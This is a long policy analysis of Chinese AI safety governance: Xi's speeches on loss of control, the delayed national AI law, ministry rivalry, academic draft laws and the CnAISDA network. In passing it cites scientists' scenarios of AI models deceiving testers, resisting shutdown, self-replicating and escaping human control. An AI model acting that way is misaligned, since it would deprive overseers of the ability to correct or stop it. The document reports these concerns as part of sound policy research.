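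The party's study guide to the resolution, which Xi reportedly edited himself, is much more explicit. It tells officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", and to regulate before harm occurs rather than after. It also says that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must therefore remain controllable. "Controllable" can hardly mean "free of foreign chips" in that sentence. But China had used nearly the same words about mankind's fate in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text from October 2023, so the guide may be repeating an approved line.

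A December 2024 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities, gives some idea of how people in those circles understood the clause. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the essay predicted that AI safety would be a key area of work for the next five years because the plenum had included it. The dangers it covered included the use of AI for cyberattacks, its use for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and China developing AI more slowly than other countries. It did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

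### Davos and the study sessions of 2025

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the party's commission on science and technology. He called unchecked international competition over AI a "gray rhino", a term for a danger that is likely but neglected, and promised that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence.

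Concordia AI took Ding's rhino remark seriously because top officials rarely use the label, and when they earlier applied it to financial risks, the government also took concrete action. The danger Ding described, though, was a race between countries rather than a loss of human control over AI. The scientists who attend IDAIS also worry about such a race, but a Chinese leader who objects to American export controls has reason to complain about it whether or not he shares their concern. Ding's comparison to a car's brakes also presents safety as a way to develop AI faster.

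On 25 February, the government published the first revision of its National Emergency Response Plan since 2005, which lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on "constructing a safer China", Xi again placed AI under public security, alongside much the same issues as in the resolution, and called for prevention in advance. Both texts were domestic, so they were unlikely to have been written to impress foreigners. But the government's annual work report in March had new passages on large models and robots, and nothing on AI safety.

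At the April 2025 study session on AI, Xi said that the technology brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the official summary devoted a whole paragraph to safety, where such texts usually have a sentence or two. Specialists who commented briefly on the session in DigiChina's *Forum* interpreted this quite differently. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention language models, AI agents or AGI, and Zheng Nanning, the lecturer, came from an older branch of the field. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They thought it plausible that the Politburo had discussed the most advanced risks, but noted that Xi had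 given no examples of them.

Toner's reading best fits the published text, but that text is a summary, and the next relevant session showed that such summaries can leave out a lot.

### January 2026: technology out of control

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and AI-driven robots. In the state news agency's summary, published the next day and translated by CSIS as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks".

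CGTN (2026) reported that *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's main journal, would print an article by Xi on the subject on 1 June. The article was the January speech. In the full Chinese text, the same passage lists the risks Xi wanted officials to prepare for: technology running out of control (技术失控), ethical lapses and the misuse of data. He also wanted a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he had for AI the previous April.

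So the most interesting phrase in the passage was missing from the public record for four months. Someone may likewise have raised loss of control in April 2025, even though the summary from that month doesn't mention it. But the party edits speeches before it prints them, so an editor could have added the phrase after January.

Xi was also speaking about technology in general, and a fusion reactor or an engineered microbe can get out of control too. Most of the speech is about winning the competition in technology. Earlier in it, he called for extraordinary measures to obtain core technologies that foreigners could withhold, and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of science and industry.

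### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave the opening speech. In the official English version, *Full text* (2026), he asked near the start, "How to get along with thinking machines?" Risk was the second of his four main points, after openness and innovation. He said countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" and take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks". At the end he called on them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

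The Chinese version of that last passage is stronger. According to the Chinese in the bilingual text on a provincial government website, the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments have to improve their measures against loss of control (失控), and the more precisely they have to judge how much to regulate. The official English translation keeps the mention of AI's "staggering speed" but drops the link between that speed and what governments have to do. The Chinese sentence is close to an argument that the scientists make, that safety work has to keep up with capabilities, and it doesn't suggest delaying capabilities.

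Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI specifically. The mention was also public, whereas Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI came from Politburo sessions that outsiders knew only from summaries.

The other new phrase is "inherent and secondary" (内生和衍生). Inherent risks come from within the technology, for example when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend and cannot explain. Secondary risks follow from its use. Xi didn't define either term, but the distinction resembles the one TC260 had been using to sort risks in its Framework. Arcesati considers the phrase a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models. The sign is modest, but the older phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" didn't distinguish between a faulty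 model and the misuse of a sound one.

Both expressions soon became standard. On 15 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered questions about American AI researchers, one of whom had said that people in the field seriously believed AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports Guo's reply that China had "noted" the remarks, took inherent and secondary risks seriously, and wanted stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". Guo neither endorsed nor disputed the prediction about extinction. He repeated China's existing position that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should play the main role.

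### What Xi may have meant

Arcesati doubts that the leadership means the same thing by losing control of AI as foreign safety researchers, who worry mainly about alignment. She doesn't think Xi's speech or other signals from Beijing clearly show that concern. She points to an essay that the party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. Taken at face value, it suggests a wider idea of human control, in which people also keep their own judgement and power in a world full of AI. Someone who let even a perfectly obedient machine make every decision would have lost control in this sense.

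The texts mostly support this doubt. Xi has not publicly mentioned models that deceive their testers or resist being shut down, the examples Yao and Zeng use. The Chinese term for "loss of control" doesn't settle the matter. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they think control requires.

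Still, alignment may be too strict a test. Gao and his co-authors had a theory of why an AGI would escape its makers, but a politician can fear that people might be unable to stop an AI system without having such a theory. "Always under human control" is broad enough to include the danger the scientists describe. Nothing in the speech shows that Xi ranks this danger above misuse, which he mentioned in the same sentence.

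Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that the leadership's attention grew partly because Chinese models improved. When they lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought that regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, the danger is, in her view, nearer. She adds that China wants to lead on global governance, which requires it to engage with worries that other countries share. Lu noticed that safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks, and that Xi had also given it more substance at a meeting in Beijing a few days before Shanghai. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) records that meeting, which took place on 8 July and included the members of both national academies.

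The first half of Lu's explanation fits 2026 well but 2024 badly. In 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced its Kimi K3 model to coincide with WAIC, and the model alarmed policymakers in Washington. In his speech of 8 July, printed in Hubei Daily (2026), Xi had put AI first among the fields in which China was producing major original results. The resolution and the study guide, however, came out in 2024, months before the DeepSeek models that persuaded much of the world, and apparently the Chinese leadership too, that China was catching up.

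Diplomacy also explains only part of the leadership's language. Xi made his clearest statement about AI in front of foreign guests, while announcing the establishment of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks much of what China presented there was intended for developing countries. That helps explain why Xi spoke publicly about loss of control when he did. It doesn't explain a study guide for party officials, an emergency plan or a warning given behind closed doors in January.

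Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to tighter regulation, most immediately more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release, even though Xi also reaffirmed his support for open-source AI. She may be right, but Singer also expected imminent regulation in April 2025, after Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Fifteen months later, in Shanghai, Xi was still urging governments to put all four in place. Wagner and Zhou were more cautious in 2025, because the standards bodies already had detailed work plans and it wasn't clear that a speech would speed them up. The new version of the Framework, which the authorities released the day before Guo's remarks, is still only guidance.

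### How the warning could have reached Xi

Lectures to the Politburo are the most direct route on record from AI experts to the party leadership. Gao spoke in October 2018, Zheng in April 2025, and Yu Xiaohui of CAICT in January 2026. What they said about risk is not documented. Gao's lecture came about three years before his paper on the dangers of AGI, so he may not have made the same argument to the Politburo. The leadership used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" at the 2018 session, but probably in the older, national-security sense that Sheehan describes.

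Yu fits the timing best, since Xi warned about technology out of control in the speech he gave after hearing Yu. But the timing is limited evidence that Yu supplied the phrase. Xi's staff presumably drafted most of the speech beforehand, although they could have seen Yu's recommendations. CAICT's own researchers had also ranked loss of control fairly low two months earlier. If Yu did supply the phrase, the industry ministry's technical staff would deserve more of the credit than the circle around Yao.

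Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024, a month before the plenum. According to The Economist, he praised Yao's work on AI. The letter is good evidence that Yao's warnings had not damaged his standing, but it does little to show that they had changed Xi's mind. Xi could praise Yao's work without agreeing with him about catastrophe, and the party's drafters had already been working on the resolution for months.

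In July 2023, on his last trip to Beijing, the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger, then aged 100, warned Xi in person about the catastrophic risks of AI. This is the only known case of someone making the argument to Xi directly, and his reaction isn't public. American technology executives and former officials then continued the conversation with Chinese counterparts in informal meetings called the "Kissinger Dialogues". Kissinger probably didn't prompt the leadership's initial concern about AI risks, because the Politburo had already told officials in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, to promote general-purpose AI and guard against its risks.

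The scientists' own best opportunity to influence the plenum's resolution came in March 2024, four months before it was adopted, when the IDAIS participants presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing. The meeting's effect on the text is inferred from the order of events, as are the effects of the letter and Kissinger's visit.

### The four questions

1. Did the wording come from the scientists? Some of it probably did, by a slow route. In 2021 the expert committee that Xue Lan chairs adopted a norm to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and Xi used the same words in Shanghai. Wagner and Zhou also found mechanisms in the committee's text that resemble Xi's monitoring and emergency response. By 2026, however, the phrase about human control had been in Chinese diplomatic documents for almost three years, so his speechwriters had no need to consult the committee. Singer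 suggested another loan, the description of AI as a "global public good", which he traced to the 2024 IDAIS statement from Venice. This one is less convincing. The Venice signatories meant AI safety, whereas Xi meant AI itself, and the "international public goods" he listed in Shanghai were mainly diplomatic initiatives and help for developing countries.

2. Was there a channel to the decision? There were several. Scientists had access to the Politburo and to senior officials, but no published record connects a particular warning with a particular sentence.

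3. Which body gained, and which resisted? None gained visibly from the words alone. When the plenum called for oversight of AI safety, it was an open question which department would be in charge. In his January 2026 speech, Xi warned against conflicting orders from many departments and wanted the party centre to lead on future industries. Officials are unlikely to oppose language from Xi openly. Those who dislike it can leave it out of their own plans, or wait for someone else to pay for it.

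4. What other cause could explain the result? For the Shanghai speech, the progress of Chinese models and the wish to lead global governance would probably have been enough. The scientists have a stronger claim to the resolution and study guide of 2024, when Chinese models were further behind and the party had less to gain from discussing the dangers of the most advanced ones. Even then they had competition. Besides Kissinger's warning, Britain had held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which a Chinese vice-minister attended, and Premier Li Qiang had stressed AI safety at Davos two months after that.

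## The national AI law and the dispute between ministries

China still has no national AI law, more than three years after the State Council first announced one. The Economist blamed the delay on a turf war between ministries, some concerned with safety and others with speed. If that was right, some ministries shared the scientists' fears by 2024 but were losing the dispute. The official plans and the public arguments about the law only partly support this account.

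### When the law left the agenda

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress each publish a yearly plan of the laws they intend to work on. The AI law first appeared in the State Council's plan for 2023. The plan's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists 17 bills due to go to the legislature, each with the ministry responsible for drafting it, followed by a long list of bills still in preparation, with no ministries named. The AI law was in the second list. Caixin Global's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) described the law's aim as regulating AI-generated content while promoting innovation, which is very different from preventing loss of control.

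The bill was on the preparatory list again in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A year later, the State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) listed 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, none of them an AI law. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) gives the wording that replaced the bill, and Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), an interview with two law professors, gives the wording for 2026.

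| Plan | What it contained on AI |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 and 2024 | A draft AI law, among the bills in preparation |
| State Council, 2025 | No AI law; "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI" |
| State Council, 2026 | Faster "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI |
| Standing Committee, 2024 and 2025 | "Legislative projects" on the healthy development of AI |
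| Standing Committee, 2026 | The same projects, with an instruction to press on with research and drafting, and a review if circumstances allow |

The State Council dropped the law from its plan in May 2025, nine months after The Economist reported that it had fallen off the government's agenda. The magazine may have meant the legislature's plan for 2024, dated 8 May of that year (NPC Observer, 2024), which had projects on AI but no named bill. The law firm Akin Gump had told clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the draft would go to the legislature for review that year, although the State Council had only listed it as in preparation.

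A place in the lower tier did not mean that a bill would advance soon. Bills on telecommunications, broadcasting and consumption tax were there in 2023 and were still there in 2025. The State Council could have left the AI law there too, so its removal looks like a deliberate decision rather than just a result of slow drafting.

The decision didn't last. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up the study of AI legislation, and in May the word "comprehensive" appeared in the State Council's plan. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said that China would speed up "foundational,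 comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported Wang's remarks, noted that China still had no national AI law. None of these officials gave a date for a draft.

### What the ministries wanted

The Economist described MIIT as favoring safety, because the ministry had called for tests of whether models threaten humans, and described MOST and the NDRC as favoring speed. The magazine did not name the CAC, which is odd, since the CAC wrote most of the binding rules.

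MIIT is an unlikely advocate of caution because its job is to promote industry. In October 2026 it was publicising the first investments of a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund. Its research institute, CAICT, does look for dangers. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Concordia AI reported that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that CAICT rated two of the models high-risk. These tests were serious, but they dealt with cyberattacks, and in the same month CAICT placed loss of control well down its list of priorities. The Economist's description of MIIT may be accurate and still tell us little about what MIIT wanted from a law.

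MOST only partly fits its label. It led the implementation of the 2017 national AI plan, when the state was spending heavily on AI and regulating it very little. But the expert committee that Xue Lan chairs is also attached to MOST, and Asia Society notes that a MOST vice-minister has represented China at AI safety meetings abroad, including the 2025 Paris summit.

The evidence that the NDRC favours speed is much stronger. Singer and Sheehan describe a procedure it promoted after 2022, under which officials assess how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence. This procedure allows the NDRC to object to a costly safety rule without denying the risk. Asia Society adds that the NDRC's work on AI is mostly about data centres and industrial policy, not the safety of frontier models. But in November 2026 an NDRC official promised the comprehensive law, along with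 safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life of an AI system. The NDRC may have changed its position, or it may have concluded that a law was coming and wanted to be the one to shape it.

The CAC's interests are the best available guide to its position. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), told Legal Daily that the state should eventually give algorithm filing and security assessments a higher legal rank than ministry rules. The CAC runs the filing system, so a law that did this would strengthen it, while a law that created a new AI agency would weaken it. On safety, the CAC doesn't clearly belong to either camp. A month after The Economist's article, the CAC's standards committee included a scenario of AI escaping human control in the first version of the Framework.

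Finally, The Economist took a speech on 11 July 2024 as a sign of deadlock. It reported that the official responsible for writing the law had warned against putting either safety or expediency first. The speaker was almost certainly Wang Hongyu, who gave a keynote on the AI law in Beijing that day. Geopolitechs identifies Wang as head of the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the legal staff of the legislature's Standing Committee. Wang therefore didn't work for any of the quarrelling ministries, or for the State Council, which had listed the bill for preparation.

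The warning is also close to a stock phrase. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), a symposium of legal scholars, made "equal weight to safety and development" the core aim of an AI law. An official who repeats the phrase could be trying to calm a dispute or could just be saying what is expected.

### The scholars' drafts

No official draft has been published, so most of what outsiders know about a possible Chinese AI law comes from academics. Their texts have no legal standing, which is easy to miss because some circulate under the title "Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China".

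A team at CASS led by Zhou Hui finished the first expert draft, a model law, in August 2023, two months after the State Council's announcement. Concordia AI organised the English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft proposed a national AI office to take charge of the field. A second version followed in April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

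The second version requires a licence only for developers whose AI is on a "negative list", while others just have to register. Akin Gump explains the split as a way to avoid compliance burdens heavy enough to upset business. A frontier model would need a licence only if the government put it on the list, so the same text could produce a strict or a very loose regime.

A group of law professors led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published the rival draft in March 2024. According to AGORA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), it focuses special supervision on a category called "critical AI". It is more detailed on liability. In CSET's translation (Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*), the draft sets out when developers, providers or users are liable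 for misuse, allows developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and protects content that people make with AI's help. Zhang has since argued for exempting some open-source developers from liability, but only if they make no money from the model, publish much more than its weights and keep fixing flaws that users report.

Neither team ignored extreme risks. In 2025, Zhou and Zhang co-wrote an article in *Science* with Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. According to *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), they praised China's exemptions for research and open-source models but wanted "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and wanted Chinese developers to provide better evidence that their safety measures work.

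Zhou went much further in an essay late that year, citing leading AI scientists on the danger that superintelligent systems could pose to human survival. Zhou proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou presented this as a further step after the passage of a comprehensive AI law, which China does not have.

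The newest draft focuses less on catastrophe. Four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, released version 1.0 in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduced it with questions about whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, and how the victim of a deepfake video can collect evidence. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also addressed companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many approvals in advance and heavy burdens on small firms. Yao and the other IDAIS signatories want approval in advance for the most powerful models. The law could meet both demands by creating a separate tier for those models, but drafters in late 2026 were evidently under pressure to require fewer checks before release.

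There has never been agreement on who would be in charge. The AI office proposed in the model law would have taken work away from existing agencies. In *人工智能立法:欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) listed the lack of a clear regulator as one of five faults in China's approach to AI legislation, and suggested that central and local authorities share responsibility. They also warned that treating everything as a security matter would harm industry.

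### What China did instead

China's closest equivalent to a national AI law is a single article of the Cybersecurity Law, Article 20. The legislature added it on 28 October 2025, when it amended the law for the first time since it took effect in 2017, and the article has been in force since January 2026. Under it, the state supports AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety/security oversight, and encourages the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

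The article is in the chapter on support and promotion, and Concordia AI points out that it creates no binding duties for developers and names no particular danger. But Zhi told Legal Daily that the change gave a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. Zhi may eventually be right, since a CAC lawyer could try to use the sentence on monitoring and assessment as the legal grounds that a new ministry rule needs. That sentence would still be a weak basis for requiring a company to prove that its model can't escape control.

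Courts have taken over some of the questions about liability. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, on the express premise that China had no dedicated AI law, according to the National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*. Unless another law provides otherwise, a developer is liable only if it was at fault. In the Chinese text, which Mondaq reproduces, judges are to consider how autonomous and risky the system was and what precautions were technically possible, and to distinguish open from closed models and general from specialised ones. The guidance is sensible for a dispute over a cloned voice but can do little about a catastrophe, since a court acts after the harm and no developer could pay for a disaster on the scale that Gao Wen or Zeng Yi describe.

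Cities and provinces have also been legislating. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine 瞭望, presents their efforts as a trial run for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. The CAC and other central agencies have continued to issue narrower measures, including rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025 and guidelines on AI agents in May 2026.

### Why the law stalled

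Rivalry between agencies is a plausible cause. Singer and Sheehan describe relations within the Chinese bureaucracy as fiercely competitive, with budgets and careers at stake. Asia Society thinks the fragmentation is deliberate, since Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders rather than giving it all to one chain of command. A comprehensive law would force a choice about who has authority over AI, which this arrangement avoids. Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, said in the Legal Daily interview that the law should concentrate on the overall framework, including who has the power to decide what. This is good legal advice, but the division of power is probably the hardest part for ministries to agree on.

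Still, there is little evidence that rivalry stopped the law. The Economist quoted no official describing the fight, and no ministry has published a competing draft. The State Council didn't name a ministry to write any of the bills in the lower tier, so its failure to name one for this bill doesn't indicate a dispute. The agencies also kept cooperating on other AI rules, including those for chatbots and the guidelines on agents. They are rivals over some things, including who gets to test models, but "turf war" is too strong a term for what anyone has documented about the law.

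Fear of burdening industry is a better-supported explanation for the delay. Singer and Sheehan link the delay to the same economic slump that helped soften the chatbot rules. Zhang Linghan summed up the mood in an article title that called failure to develop the greatest threat to security.

The timing counts against this explanation. The State Council kept the bill on its list through the worst of the slump and dropped it in May 2025, after DeepSeek had restored confidence in Chinese AI. Under Singer and Sheehan's theory, that confidence should have made the leadership more willing to impose control. They do accept that the picture in 2025 was mixed, because the economy stayed weak and venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. A law could also have helped companies. The *Science* article that Alibaba and DeepSeek staff co-wrote suggested a consolidated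 law to simplify overlapping rules.

Officials and their advisers prefer to say that China chose a different method. Zhang argued in two newspaper essays in 2025 that the approach was "evolving, not stalling", as Concordia AI put it. In Zhang's view, AI requires changes across the whole legal system, such as new provisions on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law, along with "small, fast, and targeted" regulations, and a comprehensive law should come last. The State Council's plan for 2025 includes a revision of that traffic law, to be drafted by the Ministry of Public Security. A government white paper on national security, published in the same month as the plan, called for faster legislation on AI while stressing agile governance and quick responses. This call for more rules in a security document doesn't fit well with a simple account in which security officials block regulation.

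Zhi defends the same sequence. He argues that a comprehensive law written too early would try to cover everything and end up as vague principles. The right time, he says, depends on how well legislators understand how the technology is developing, how industry uses it and how existing rules have worked. China Daily published much of this argument in English in *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026).

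Zhou, who works at the same CASS institute as Zhi, disagrees. Zhou calls the existing rules fragmented, badly coordinated and weakly enforced, and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. For extreme risks, Zhou has the better argument. Legislators can correct a labelling rule after seeing how it works, but the scientists warn that there may be no second attempt after a loss of control. The narrow rules have not dealt adequately with these risks so far. An early technical document behind the national standard on generative AI mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but Concordia AI found that the standard's drafters removed this and did not restore it in the final version.

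The preference for narrow rules fits what the government did between 2023 and 2026 better than the other explanations do. But officials would also cite that preference if the real reason were a deadlock or lobbying by companies, so their statements are weak evidence for it. I think the record is best explained with only a modest role for rivalry between ministries: concern for industry made a broad law unattractive, narrow rules were a workable substitute, and nobody had to settle who would be in charge.

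### The scientists and the law

The wording of the official plans shows no obvious influence from the scientists. The phrase "healthy development" suits people who want AI to grow, and the drafts that academics have published deal mainly with ordinary harms. The scientists' influence is clearest in Zhou's safety valve, which is explicitly based on AI scientists' warnings and resembles their calls for power to stop dangerous work. It remains a proposal in an academic journal.

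Scientists' concerns could reach the lawmaking process through lawyers. Government advisers helped write the CASS model law, and Zhang Linghan has served on the same United Nations advisory body as Zeng Yi. But even among lawyers, support for legislating soon has weakened, or was never as strong as it looked. The 2024 symposium's editors called support for faster legislation the mainstream academic view. By late 2025 Zhou, one of the contributors, admitted that the legal community had no consensus on whether China currently needed a comprehensive law.

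The CAC probably gained most from the delay, since its rules remained the main ones binding AI companies. The NDRC could still weigh each new rule against growth, and by November 2026 it was publicly supporting the law. Nobody has identified an agency that opposed the bill because it dismissed the scientists' fears.

A weak economy, companies' complaints and the habit of legislating piece by piece would have been enough to delay the law even without scientists' warnings about extinction. These factors are a much weaker explanation for its return in 2026. Xi's growing attention to AI risk may have helped, although the justice minister promised faster work four months before Xi spoke in Shanghai. The NDRC's description of the law in November was also broad enough to suit people who wanted safety rules, cheaper data or both.

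## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the contest over who tests models

When the Central Committee called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, many observers expected China to soon found an AI safety institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* These institutes are government-backed bodies that study the dangers of advanced AI and often test models for them. Britain and the United States had announced the first two in November 2023. A ministry would presumably have had to run China's institute, which would have given that ministry a strong claim to decide which models were safe.

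The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. Its launch didn't settle who would test Chinese models, and several bodies now do some of that work.

### How the association came about

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the association's origins from dozens of interviews. In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several Chinese panellists spoke enthusiastically about a possible Chinese institute. After the plenum in July, people in the field debated its form and who should lead it, and rival groups put themselves forward. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute.

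In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later used. Either the founders had already decided to form a network five months before the launch, or they later adopted the name from Zeng's slide.

China also had a diplomatic reason to found an AI safety body. In November 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes, with ten members, met for the first time in San Francisco. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) says that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings but that China was not a member, at least partly because it had no institute. Observers also wondered whether the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or whether Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute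 and then not being invited.

CnAISDA made its debut at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It has eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute
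- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under the industry ministry

CCID is an unusual member because it has done little work on AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the development side so that people concerned with safety don't dominate. Neither Zeng's own Beijing safety institute nor a similarly named group in Shanghai was a member. (DigiChina dates the launch of Zeng's institute to September 2024 rather than February 2025.) None of the eight members is a CAC body.

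The association's website named ten experts at the launch but no director. The experts include Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has been its main public spokesperson. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

Fu said that the association had government support, without saying whose. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the NDRC, became the first official to confirm the support in public, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's confirmation fits their suggestion but doesn't prove it. If they were right, the scientists' institute, which had no power to slow AI development, was sponsored by the agency with the strongest reputation for favouring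 speed.

At the launch, CnAISDA presented six proposals for international cooperation. Most are conventional diplomacy about the United Nations, shared standards and help for developing countries. But the founders also wanted the world to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version also mentions existential risks but asks only for early warning, without thresholds. A threshold is more demanding because someone has to define it, and a company's model can then cross it. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

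### What the scientists gained

Singer and colleagues describe Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who promote an idea for years and use their connections to get officials to adopt it. Fu had diplomatic experience. Xue advises the State Council and had led the drafting of a 2024 paper on AI safety as a global public good, published by several Chinese institutions. Zeng had warned the UN Security Council about the possibility of human extinction. Yao had won a Turing Award and received a letter from Xi. They promoted a kind of institution that already existed abroad, in a form that suited the government, which wanted a place in international meetings but did not want to choose a winner among its own institutions.

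Their concern seems sincere. Singer and colleagues quote Yao telling WAIC in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". This is much stronger than the two mild accounts of his remarks there, and makes The Economist's report that he ranked AI above nuclear weapons easier to believe. On 18 July 2026 Yao gave an optimistic talk at WAIC, but that evening he also opened a closed workshop organised by CnAISDA. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that he named three kinds of risk from the most advanced AI there: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and the erosion of people's own thinking.

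The association gave these people an official platform. At WAIC in July 2025 it ran a three-hour plenary, the first main session in the conference's history to focus on AI safety. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, who would lecture to the Politburo six months later, warned that AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT also released revised voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies at the session. Before the conference, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton had met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and safety was on the agenda.

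Concordia AI also noticed that Zheng Nanning, who had lectured to the Politburo on AI that April, used his keynote at the conference to speak publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI for the first time. He argued that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. The speech makes it more plausible that he raised the subject with the Politburo, though it doesn't show what he said there.

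Foreign recognition has been partial. More than 70 people attended the July 2026 workshop, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States and Singapore. But in March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the US government had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. The listing bars American organisations from trading with the academy or giving it technology. It probably also discourages joint technical work, although it doesn't forbid conversation.

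The scientists gained much less at home. AI Frontiers called the association "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Its members can test models under their own names, but no public record shows that CnAISDA can demand a model from a company or stop a release.

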